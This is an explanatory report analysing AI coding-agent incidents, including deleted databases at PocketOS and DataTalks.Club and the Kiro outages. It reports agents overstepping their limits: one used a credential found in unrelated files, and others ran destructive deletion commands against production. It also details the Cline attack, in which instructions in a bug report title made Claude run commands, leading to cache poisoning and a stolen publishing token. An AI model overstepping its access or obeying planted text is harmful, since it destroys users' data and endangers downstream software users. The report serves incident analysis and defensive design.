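The official record also contains guesses about why agents acted as they did. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task". An AI model wrote that summary. Crane's post says only that the agent ran into an obstacle and chose a terrible way round it, not that it misinterpreted the task.

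### Who was to blame

Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in the Replit case. Replit made the agent, hosted the database and designed the product to keep development and live data in one place. Lemkin could not have separated them as Replit later did for everyone. He can be faulted for keeping important contacts in a trial project and for trusting the agent's output about the rollback, but Masad was right to accept that the deletion should not have been possible.

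PocketOS is harder, because four companies were involved and each could have prevented the loss.

Anthropic's model took the decisive step when it searched unrelated files for a key and used it for something nobody had requested. It had instructions to be careful and could have stopped to ask. Few people would excuse a human contractor for doing the same just because the key was easy to find. Crane was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so buying a better one was not a solution. Only Anthropic can make this behaviour rarer for all of the model's users at once, whichever host they use.

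Cursor decides which of the model's commands run without human review. According to Crane, it advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and a member of its team had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the mode meant to keep the agent from making changes. The Daily WTF defends Cursor. Cursor's documentation says the agent needs approval for every action through a third-party connector unless the customer waives this, and the site assumes PocketOS had done so. But the agent sent the command with curl, a common command-line program, rather than through Railway's connector, so a waiver for the connector would not explain what happened. Crane doesn't say which command-line programs the agent was free to run, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor's guardrail failed or PocketOS had switched it off.

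The case against Railway is that it already knew the risks. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours because people delete things by accident, but its API had no such delay. Railway admits that the easiest way to create a token produced one with too much power. The day before the deletion, it was promoting its connector to people who use coding agents. In Latent Space's *Railway*, an interview recorded before May 19, Cooper said that an agent let loose on production without safe ways to copy data would destroy the database: "It's not a matter of if, but when." A host that believes this should protect against it. Railway closed the gap within days, so the fix can't have been very difficult. It had the offsite copies all along, yet for more than a day it could not tell a customer in crisis whether the data was recoverable.

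Crane's post describes the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design. genxjamerican, in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, points out that this list leaves out PocketOS itself. PocketOS left a powerful token in a plain file without finding out what the token could do. It relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the disk. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS had once made backups outside Railway and then stopped. The rental companies had chosen PocketOS to look after their bookings, and most had probably never heard of Railway. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time of writing, which is a reason to read the post as one side's case in a dispute.

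Railway and PocketOS deserve most of the blame. Either could have reduced the deletion to a nuisance on its own, Railway by applying the deletion delay it already had and PocketOS by keeping a nightly copy at another company. Neither measure requires predicting what a model will do. Anthropic and Cursor can and should make such deletions less frequent, but a business that keeps its only recent backup where an agent can delete it is relying on the agent never to make this mistake.

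## A small team's own account of a deletion: DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev lost a production database two months before the PocketOS incident. He mostly blames himself, which makes his account easier to learn from than Crane's, which presents one side of a dispute. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses on data and machine learning have attracted more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He is the only person running the course platform's servers, and he uses an AI agent to help.

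On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed that platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS recovered the database about a day later. The main source is Grigorev's write-up, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

### Terraform and its state file

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. The user describes what should exist in a set of text files, the configuration. Terraform also keeps a **state file**, which records the real resource that belongs to each entry. On each run it compares the two. For the music site, the comparison might look like this:

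| Configuration | State file | What Terraform does |
|---|---|---|
| database "bookings" | db-7731 | Nothing |
| server "website" | no entry | Creates a server |
| no entry | server-0412 | Deletes server-0412 |

The command `terraform plan` lists the differences and `terraform apply` carries out the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform destroy` deletes everything the configuration manages. In practice, that means everything in the state file. HashiCorp intends the command mainly for clearing away temporary test systems.

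Terraform needs a state file to identify existing resources because it can't do so from the cloud account alone. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes tried to identify resources by their labels, but not every resource can carry one. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again, even if a complete system is already running. By default, the file is stored on the user's own computer.

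### The hour before the deletion

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it. He instead added it to the one that managed DataTalks.Club, because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had taken the advice, a mistake with the new site would probably not have affected DataTalks.Club.

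At about 10 PM the agent ran `terraform plan` on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, though he had assumed it was in S3, AWS's file storage. The plan contained about a hundred new resources, when he had expected five or six. The mismatch was a reason to stop, but he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips requests for permission, so the agent was applying the plan while he was still taking it in. He interrupted it after it had created some of the duplicate resources.

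Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those, although at that point he could have fetched the state file and sorted them out himself. In the interview he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him a list first. The write-up mentions neither instruction, and neither account makes clear whether he saw a list.

While the agent was deleting, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer and copied the archive to the laptop. He wrongly thought the clean-up was over and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked it into its working folder, and the production state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates. Grigorev did not notice. He told Rootly that he should have checked that the agent had finished before mentioning the archive.

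The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This would have been reasonable with the earlier state file, but with the new one the command deleted production. It probably left any remaining duplicates in place, because the new file did not list them.

This was the last chance to stop the deletion. Running `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed what would be deleted, including the course database, without deleting anything. Terraform also normally shows such a list before a destroy and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation.

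By about 11 PM the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers (which spread visitors across servers) were gone.

### What Grigorev approved

Grigorev admits that he rejected the agent's advice about a separate project, left the clean-up to the agent, and let the destroy command run. He never knowingly approved replacing the state file.

Grigorev's two accounts of the final step differ slightly. In the write-up, the agent announces what it will do and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests it and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." So it is unclear whether the agent waited for his approval. Asking him to approve the command by name would not have prevented the deletion either way, because he believed it would remove only duplicates. He needed to review and approve the list of resources it would delete.

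Claude made the decisive technical mistake, so Grigorev is too generous in thinking it isn't to blame. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`, "because I know exactly what that does." Claude did both, and unlike Grigorev, it had evidence of the swap in its own commands. Grigorev is responsible for letting it work on production without checks. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's request for comment by publication.

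### The missing backups and the recovery

Grigorev stayed calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM. Then he looked for the backups and found none. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but he couldn't open it.

When a customer deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automatic backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Manual backups survive. Terraform deletes the automatic backups by default, as engineers noted in GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. They wanted to change the setting in case Terraform deleted a database by mistake, as happened to Grigorev. PocketOS's backups could also be deleted along with its database.

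Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan under which AWS promises a reply within an hour when production is down, adding about 10% to his bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots (AWS's term for backups), but found a snapshot on AWS's side that Grigorev couldn't see. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly with Terraform.

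The database was back at about 10 PM on Friday. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. The agent had taken about an hour to go from the first plan to the deletion. Recovery took about 23 hours by Grigorev's timeline, though he writes "exactly 24" in the text.

Some data may still be missing, although Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. The deletion came 21 hours after the last nightly backup. If AWS restored that snapshot, any homework that students handed in on Thursday would be missing. One course was in its final modules at the time. Grigorev gives no row count from before the deletion, so readers can't check whether the restoration was complete.

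Other AWS customers shouldn't count on the same recovery. Grigorev told Rootly that AWS keeps the backup even after a customer deletes it, but AWS's documentation says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

### The changes, and the steps they would have interrupted

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS. The separate Terraform project appears only in the interview.

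| Change | Step it would have interrupted | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State file moved to S3 | The plan for a hundred resources, and so the whole clean-up | A destroy command on any of his computers now finds production |
| New site in its own Terraform project | The mixing of the new site with production | Both sites share one AWS account |
| Agent no longer runs Terraform commands or writes files | The first apply, the swapped state file, the destroy command | Grigorev has to keep to the rule |
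| Deletion protection in Terraform and at AWS | The deletion of the database | Someone with the right credential can switch it off |
| Extra backups in S3, outside Terraform | The loss of every backup he could see | The copies can be a day old |
| Nightly test that restores a backup | None, but a spare copy would have shortened the outage | The spare can also be a day old |

The nightly test builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. AWS then stops the copy but keeps it until the next night's copy replaces it. If Grigorev had kept such a copy in February, he could have started it at 11 PM without needing AWS to find anything.

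Of the six, deletion protection gives the most benefit for the effort. AWS won't delete a database while the setting is on, and turning it on doesn't interrupt service. As with Supabase's row-level security, it is on by default only for databases that people create in the web console. With the setting on, Grigorev might still have lost his servers that night, but he could have rebuilt those without AWS's help.

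Terraform's own version, `prevent_destroy`, would have made the destroy command fail. But it is set in the configuration, not in the state file. Removing the database's whole entry from the configuration also removes the protection, and Terraform then deletes the database on the next apply, as HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns. An agent that can edit the configuration can remove the protection this way by accident. AWS's setting does not depend on the configuration, so it makes sense to use both.

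Moving the state file to S3 fixes the original cause but adds a new point of failure, since Terraform needs that file to manage anything. HashiCorp strongly recommends turning on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of a file, wherever the state is stored. Grigorev mentions turning it on for his backups, but not for the state file.

The ban on agent commands would have interrupted the most steps, but it is also the hardest change to keep up, because it takes time every day, while a setting needs no more work once it is on. Grigorev says in the write-up that agents no longer execute Terraform commands, and that he reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself. When Rootly later asked about his safeguards, he listed the protections, the backups and the separate project, but not the ban. He also said that an agent shouldn't have access to a production database, but that he accepts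 the trade-off in his own case. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban lasted.

He decided against separate AWS accounts for development and production, at least for now. He also decided against requiring approval for every change, because he would only be approving his own requests. Those choices are defensible for student homework, but a company that holds payment records should probably pay for the separate accounts.

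### How useful the write-up is to strangers

Grigorev lists the commands in order, with clock times, and explains what he believed at each step, which is the part authors most often leave out. He teaches Terraform, so readers can't dismiss the accident as a beginner's mistake and need to know why a competent person watched `terraform destroy` run and thought it "looked logical".

Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, used Grigorev's write-up to work out which controls had been missing. Some of them, such as separate credentials for planning changes and for making them, aren't addressed by Grigorev's own list of fixes. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells a product that supplies these controls. Anyone can also reproduce the Terraform half of the accident in an empty AWS account by hiding a state file, applying the configuration, putting the old file back and running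 `destroy`.

Nobody can reproduce the agent's part in the deletion, because Grigorev doesn't publish the transcript or name the model version. Ezell and colleagues put activity logs first among the things investigators need. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to make a longer list that includes message histories, tool versions, permissions and the agent's level of autonomy. They wrote the list for attacks on agents, but suggest that its description of the agent could be used for other incidents too.

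The write-up never mentions that the agent was in a mode that skipped permission requests, which came out only in the interview. This is a serious omission, because readers of the write-up can't tell why the agent began creating a hundred resources before Grigorev had looked at the plan. The two accounts also quote the agent's proposal to run `destroy` differently. One has it saying the command would be "cleaner and simpler", and the other has it saying that deleting things one by one is "boring". At least one of these must be a paraphrase. A transcript would show which, and whether the agent waited for an answer.

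Grigorev is also vague about the incident's effects. He says his AWS bill rose by 10%, but doesn't give the amount or say how many students the outage affected. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a model document about an invented outage, gives the outage's length as 66 minutes and the estimated number of lost queries as 1.21 billion. A small team can usually count its users, even if it can't always measure its losses in this way.

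Grigorev introduces his lessons with "This incident was my fault". Google advises against blaming a person, because a company can fix systems but not people. The self-blame did little harm here, since most of his changes are to systems. But an author who takes all the blame may not ask what other companies should change. Grigorev could have asked why Terraform deletes a database's backups by default, which affects many other users.

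The incident catalogues add little. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* is based on two reports, Grigorev's write-up and a news story. It correctly notes the recovery but blames an "outdated" state file, which suggests that Terraform acted on old information. The file was older, but it was dangerous because it described production correctly. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", but the data was recovered about a day later.

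## A coding agent steered by a stranger's text: the Cline package release

Unlike the data losses at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the incident at Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, involved an attacker. In February 2026 a stranger used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline's software that quietly installed a second program on users' computers. The theft very probably began with instructions in the title of a bug report, which an AI agent at Cline read and followed.

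This is a supply chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with a product that people already trust and users install the altered version themselves. Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that coding tools are attractive targets because they run with all the developer's permissions, often on a machine that holds credentials and source code. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

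### From a bug report to a release

Cline develops its software in public on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. On December 21, 2025, the company added an agent to sort these reports. Each new report started an automated job on a temporary computer, where Claude read it, looked through the code and responded.

The job copied each report's title straight into Claude's instructions, so a stranger could write part of the prompt, much as the attacker in EchoLeak could by sending an email.

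Claude also had far more tools than it needed for sorting reports. It could edit files and run any command on the temporary computer. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project, and Claude carried out the planted instruction in every attempt (he doesn't say how many). The instruction resembled a routine preparation step, and the harmful code ran before the model could read it, so even a more suspicious model might not have noticed anything. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

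Cline had limited the damage the sorting job could do directly. The job could read the project's code but not change it, and it could write only to bug reports. But GitHub also gives each project a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Any job on the project's main branch can write to the cache, even if it was never meant to use it, and someone checking the sorting job's permissions would probably have missed this. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the software, took some of its files from the same cache. An intruder who controlled the sorting job could leave altered files there, and the release job would run them.

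The release job held tokens meant for publishing test versions of Cline, but they could also publish normal releases. Two of the three stores that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, not to a single product. The third, npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, ties tokens to a package, but Cline used the same package for its test and normal versions. The tokens also didn't expire quickly, so a thief could wait for weeks before using one. PocketOS's Railway token also gave more access than its purpose required.

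Khan and Cline agree that none of the individual techniques was new. To reach a release system this way, an attacker used to need an accepted code contribution or a developer's stolen account, but at Cline the attacker only had to file a bug report.

### Warnings and dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive |
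| January 28 (UTC) | Somebody else files a bug report containing planted instructions |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen credentials still work, and Khan tells Cline |
| February 11 | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| February 17, 3:26 AM Pacific | The stranger publishes version 2.3.0 on npm |
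| February 17, 11:23 AM | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| February 17, 11:30 AM | Cline withdraws 2.3.0 by marking it as deprecated |

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the dates don't support blaming Khan's post for the bad release, which came eight days after it. Bargury recovered the deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. Somebody had filed it twelve days before Khan published anything, using wording copied from the project where Khan had tested the attack. Khan confirmed that this test project had been public until recently.

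Khan made a mistake by leaving his test copy open to the public, which probably gave the method away. He was right to test on a copy, though, and he stresses in a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he never tested on Cline's own project. Cline's mistake was much worse, because it had had his report for almost four weeks when the other person attacked, and it needed only half an hour once it finally acted. Khan's public post probably did more good than harm, since five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing.

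Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The intruder's account had just been trying a different trick on a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The package was harmless, which also fits this theory. But the account no longer exists, and nobody has shown that the person who planted the text in January also published the package in February.

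How the token got out is also partly inferred. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, which suggest that somebody had altered the cache, but he couldn't tell how they had got in. In its postmortem, Cline explains what an attacker could have done but reports no traces of anyone doing it. Still, the planted bug report, the failed jobs and the later use of a token that the release job held fit together well, and neither Khan nor Cline suggests another route.

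### The token that stayed active

To replace a stolen credential, a team has to create a new one and revoke the old one. On February 9, Cline did this correctly for the two stores that distribute its editor extension. At npm, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page, so the check didn't reveal the mistake.

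The anonymous email gave Cline a second chance to check its credentials. The sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything and that users didn't need to do anything. It could have tried the old token and learned within minutes that it still worked. After the bad release, Cline admitted to Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

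The postmortem is otherwise frank, but it omits the email and the mistaken reassurance. Someone who read only Cline's account would think the company made one mistake, on February 9, and had no reason to check again. The email and the reassurance are public because Khan published the correspondence.

Cline had also told Khan on February 10 that its exposure was smaller because a human had to approve each normal release. That was true of Cline's own release process, but npm accepts a package from anyone with a valid token. The stranger published directly to npm, bypassing Cline's approval step.

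Cline now requires its staff to test that an old credential has stopped working. That is a cheap rule for any team to copy.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The stranger's release differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added line, which npm ran automatically after installing the package. The line installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. The release affected only Cline's command-line tool, not its extensions for code editors.

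The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the package, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took nearly eight hours to replace it. It was the middle of the night in California, which may explain the delay, but an attacker can deliberately publish at that time.

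Cline rates the impact on users as low. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, agrees, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start its background service. Bargury disagrees and calls the severity "as high as it gets". Cline is judging what the stranger did, while Bargury is judging what the stranger could have done, and users need to know both to decide whether to trust Cline. People did get software they had not asked for, so this was an incident, though a mild one. But Cline's "small exposure window" covers only the hours when the bad version was online. By then a stranger had probably had the token for about two weeks. During that time, anyone who installed the command-line tool depended on the restraint of this person, who could have used the same line to install a program that steals passwords.

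The registry of Kumar and colleagues doesn't show how often reported flaws lead to harm. Its entries for privately reported flaws and demonstrations seldom involve real harm, but it can give a later attack its own record, separate from the report that first disclosed the flaw. Khan's report would then still count as harmless after somebody else had used the flaw. The low rate of harm therefore doesn't show that companies can safely ignore such reports.

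### The Amazon Q extension and the Binance theft

In July 2025, an attacker put instructions for an AI agent into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token in the build system that had too many permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public project, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt to delete files and cloud resources, and that the extension had nearly a million installs. Amazon released the version on July 17 and didn't notice suspicious activity until July 23. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. The attacker at Cline got in by planting text for an agent to read, but the attacker at Amazon planted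 the text after getting in with the token, so a filter on incoming bug reports would not have stopped the attack.

Attackers used an internal AI tool partway through the theft of about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, quotes the company's incident report. A tampered installer infected one engineer's computer in June, and in September a fake job interview led another engineer to run malware. On October 20 the attackers used that second computer and the AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines, one of which held a token for deploying software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs transfers. The AI tool's part was to help them reach the two engineers' computers, so Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview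 led to its $6.3B hack*, overstates it in writing that the tool gave them control of the wallets. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new, and says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." That seems right, since a powerful token on a laptop is dangerous even at a company that uses no AI. How the attackers used the tool is still unclear, so the theft is not yet evidence about prompt injection. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, mentioned a compromised laptop but no AI tool.

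### Breaking the chain without relying on the model

Claude might have refused the planted instruction on another day or with a better prompt, but a team can't count on that when anyone can try again with different wording. It makes sense to assume the agent will sometimes obey a stranger and to limit the consequences.

The most direct defence is to take away the agent's tools. Khan recommends limiting an agent that sorts bug reports to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needs. Cline went further and removed its sorting agent. It says any future one will be read-only and unable to run commands. An agent limited this way can't run the code to check whether a reported bug is real, which is some of the most useful work it could do. Cline could also have let the agent run only on reports that a developer had looked at first, but then the developers would have been doing much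 of the sorting themselves.

The owners of the music site could use this approach for messages from teachers. An agent with no tools reads each message and labels it "payment", "calendar" or "other". A few lines of ordinary code check that the answer is one of those labels and forward the message to the person who handles that label. A planted instruction can at most send a message to the wrong owner, but the owners have to write the replies themselves.

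Teams can also keep release jobs away from anything that less trusted jobs can change. Cline no longer uses the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes of build time, a small delay for a defence that would have stopped this attack even with the sorting agent unchanged. The attack also shows a limit of the common advice, given by Segal, to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine. Cline's agent did run on a temporary computer, but that didn't help because the cache remained after the computer was gone.

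Separate credentials for test versions would have reduced the damage. Khan suggests publishing test versions as a separate package, with a token that works only for that package. Someone who stole the token could then attack users of the test versions, but not everyone else. In return, users who want test versions have to install a different package, and the company has another account to look after.

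Cline has also stopped using long-lived tokens at npm. GitHub now certifies the identity of the release job each time it runs, and npm accepts this in place of a stored token. Every version carries a signed record that links it to a specific job and state of the source code, so outsiders can notice a release that lacks one. But Cline's developers can't publish an urgent fix from their own computers if GitHub's system is down. Plate warns that a team must also switch off publishing with traditional tokens, because a forgotten one will otherwise still work. Replacing stored tokens would not have been enough by itself, since an intruder whose files run inside the release job can publish while the job is running. The job still must not use the shared cache.

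Users can also defend themselves by installing new versions only after they have been out for a day. Anyone who did this with Cline would never have received 2.3.0, because Cline replaced it within eight hours. However, waiting also delays genuine security fixes by a day.

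## A disputed cause: the Amazon outages

Amazon and the Financial Times (FT) disagree about whether AI caused the outages that the newspaper reported in February and March 2026. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the necessary records are inside Amazon. In the Cline case, by contrast, the company and the researcher who reported the flaw broadly agree on how the attack worked.

### Kiro and the December interruption

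AWS sells its coding agent, Kiro, to customers and also gives it to its own engineers. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, was interrupted in part of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the FT that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the FT's report.

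The FT also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied on February 20 with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China, so the event was more significant for customers there than "one of 39" suggests. In the post, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its length.

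The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Amazon told the FT it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", thereby conceding that they were involved, and it doesn't deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. Both sides say the engineer's access was part of the problem.

The FT and Amazon seem to disagree more about a second outage, which the FT linked to Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant that an attacker had tampered with in July. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. So Amazon was disputing which division had the outage, though most people who read only the post would conclude there had been no second outage.

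Both sides may have had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, and GeekWire points out that this makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. The employees may have had a grievance. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had been steering its engineers towards Kiro and away from rival tools that some of them preferred.

### The March outages

Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst was on March 5, when shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours.

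Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's systems, had staff review the outages at a weekly meeting on March 10. A document for that meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The FT saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Fortune (2026). Treadwell acknowledged in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, Roytburg writes, citing CNBC.

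Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of the outages, which NDTV repeats. On March 2, the shop showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. According to the documents, Q was part of the cause. The March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone put a change into production without the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not report any link between that change and AI. If the figures are right, about 98% of the lost orders came from the outage with no reported AI involvement, so it would be a mistake to blame AI for the combined total.

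In *Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI*, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the recent outages had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was probably the March 2 outage, though Amazon doesn't give a date.

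In the same post, Amazon states that the cause of this outage was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept, because if an engineer broke something by following an AI tool's bad advice, the advice was one of the causes. The old wiki page might have misled a human reader too, and Amazon reasonably adds that its systems should have limited the effects of the mistake. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, comments that this is a weaker defense than Amazon thinks.

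Amazon's count and the deleted phrase could both be accurate, because the count covered roughly one week and the phrase described a pattern over about half a year. There might have been one AI-related outage in the first week of March and several before it. The deletion proves little, since an editor might remove a claim because it is wrong or embarrassing.

### New approvals

Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Two people now had to review each change to these systems, and engineers had to document it in an internal approval tool, according to NDTV. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

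The FT also reported an AI-specific rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on their AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon denied requiring a sign-off on every AI-assisted change.

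The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial, because its reported rules require new approvals for all changes to those systems, including the checkout page, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The reported sign-off rule contradicts the denial, and no published document shows whether Amazon or the reporting is right.

### What each side has published

| | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
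| Cause in December | Kiro chose to delete and recreate a live environment, and no second person had to approve | An engineer's role had too much access, and the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence |
| Second outage | AWS had another one, involving Q Developer | It happened elsewhere within Amazon |
| Cause in March | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern since the third quarter of 2025 | One outage involved bad advice from an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
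| New approvals | A 90-day reset, and senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |
| Published evidence | Quotations from unnamed employees, and phrases and figures from leaked documents | Two posts and statements to reporters, with no logs, permission records or postmortem |

The press account of the March document is somewhat better supported than that of the December outage, because two news organisations reported the deletion, while the December account depends on what employees told one newspaper. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly.

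Public catalogues describe the cause with more certainty than this evidence supports. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", which neither the FT's sources nor Amazon had claimed. The sources said that engineers had allowed the changes, and Amazon said that the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages at both Amazon's online shop and AWS to AI-assisted code, although Amazon denies that the March outages involved AWS.

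The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is more careful, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" where needed. But the automatic classification below it lists AI as the main cause. The entry also includes Cost Explorer, the service that went down, among the AI systems implicated. A researcher who sorts the database by cause would count this incident as caused mainly by AI, although the cause is disputed.

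### User error and AI error

Suppose one of the music site's owners runs the agent under their own login, which gives it all of their access. The owner asks it to fix a fault in the booking calendar. The agent deletes the calendar's server and builds a new one, leaving teachers without a calendar for the rest of the day.

This outage happened because the agent chose to make the deletion and its login allowed it. Either a narrower login, which would have blocked the command, or a smaller repair by the agent would have prevented the outage. "User error" and "AI error" are therefore both true descriptions, and an owner who accepts only one will probably leave the other cause unfixed.

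Amazon told the FT that the December outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But the engineer's excess permissions could not delete anything on their own, and if the FT's sources are right, Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, used them to make the deletion.

"User error" also leaves unclear who made the mistake. Amazon's post blames a misconfigured role, which an administrator may have set up long before. In an interview reposted on longform.social, an AWS spokesperson instead describes an engineer who was confused about their own privileges. If the repost is accurate, that is a different mistake with a different remedy. Such confusion matters more when the engineer uses an agent. An engineer who types each command can have far too much access for years without using it, but an agent that inherits that access may take any action it allows, so the engineer has to know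 its limits.

According to AWS, Kiro requests authorization by default, so either someone had changed that setting or someone approved the action. AWS would not clarify what Kiro had requested authorization to do, according to the repost. If the engineer agreed to delete a live environment, most people would call that user error, but if the request was only to apply a fix, the engineer may have had no idea what would follow. Similarly, Grigorev let a destroy command run at DataTalks.Club because he believed it would remove only duplicates.

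### Could a person have done the same?

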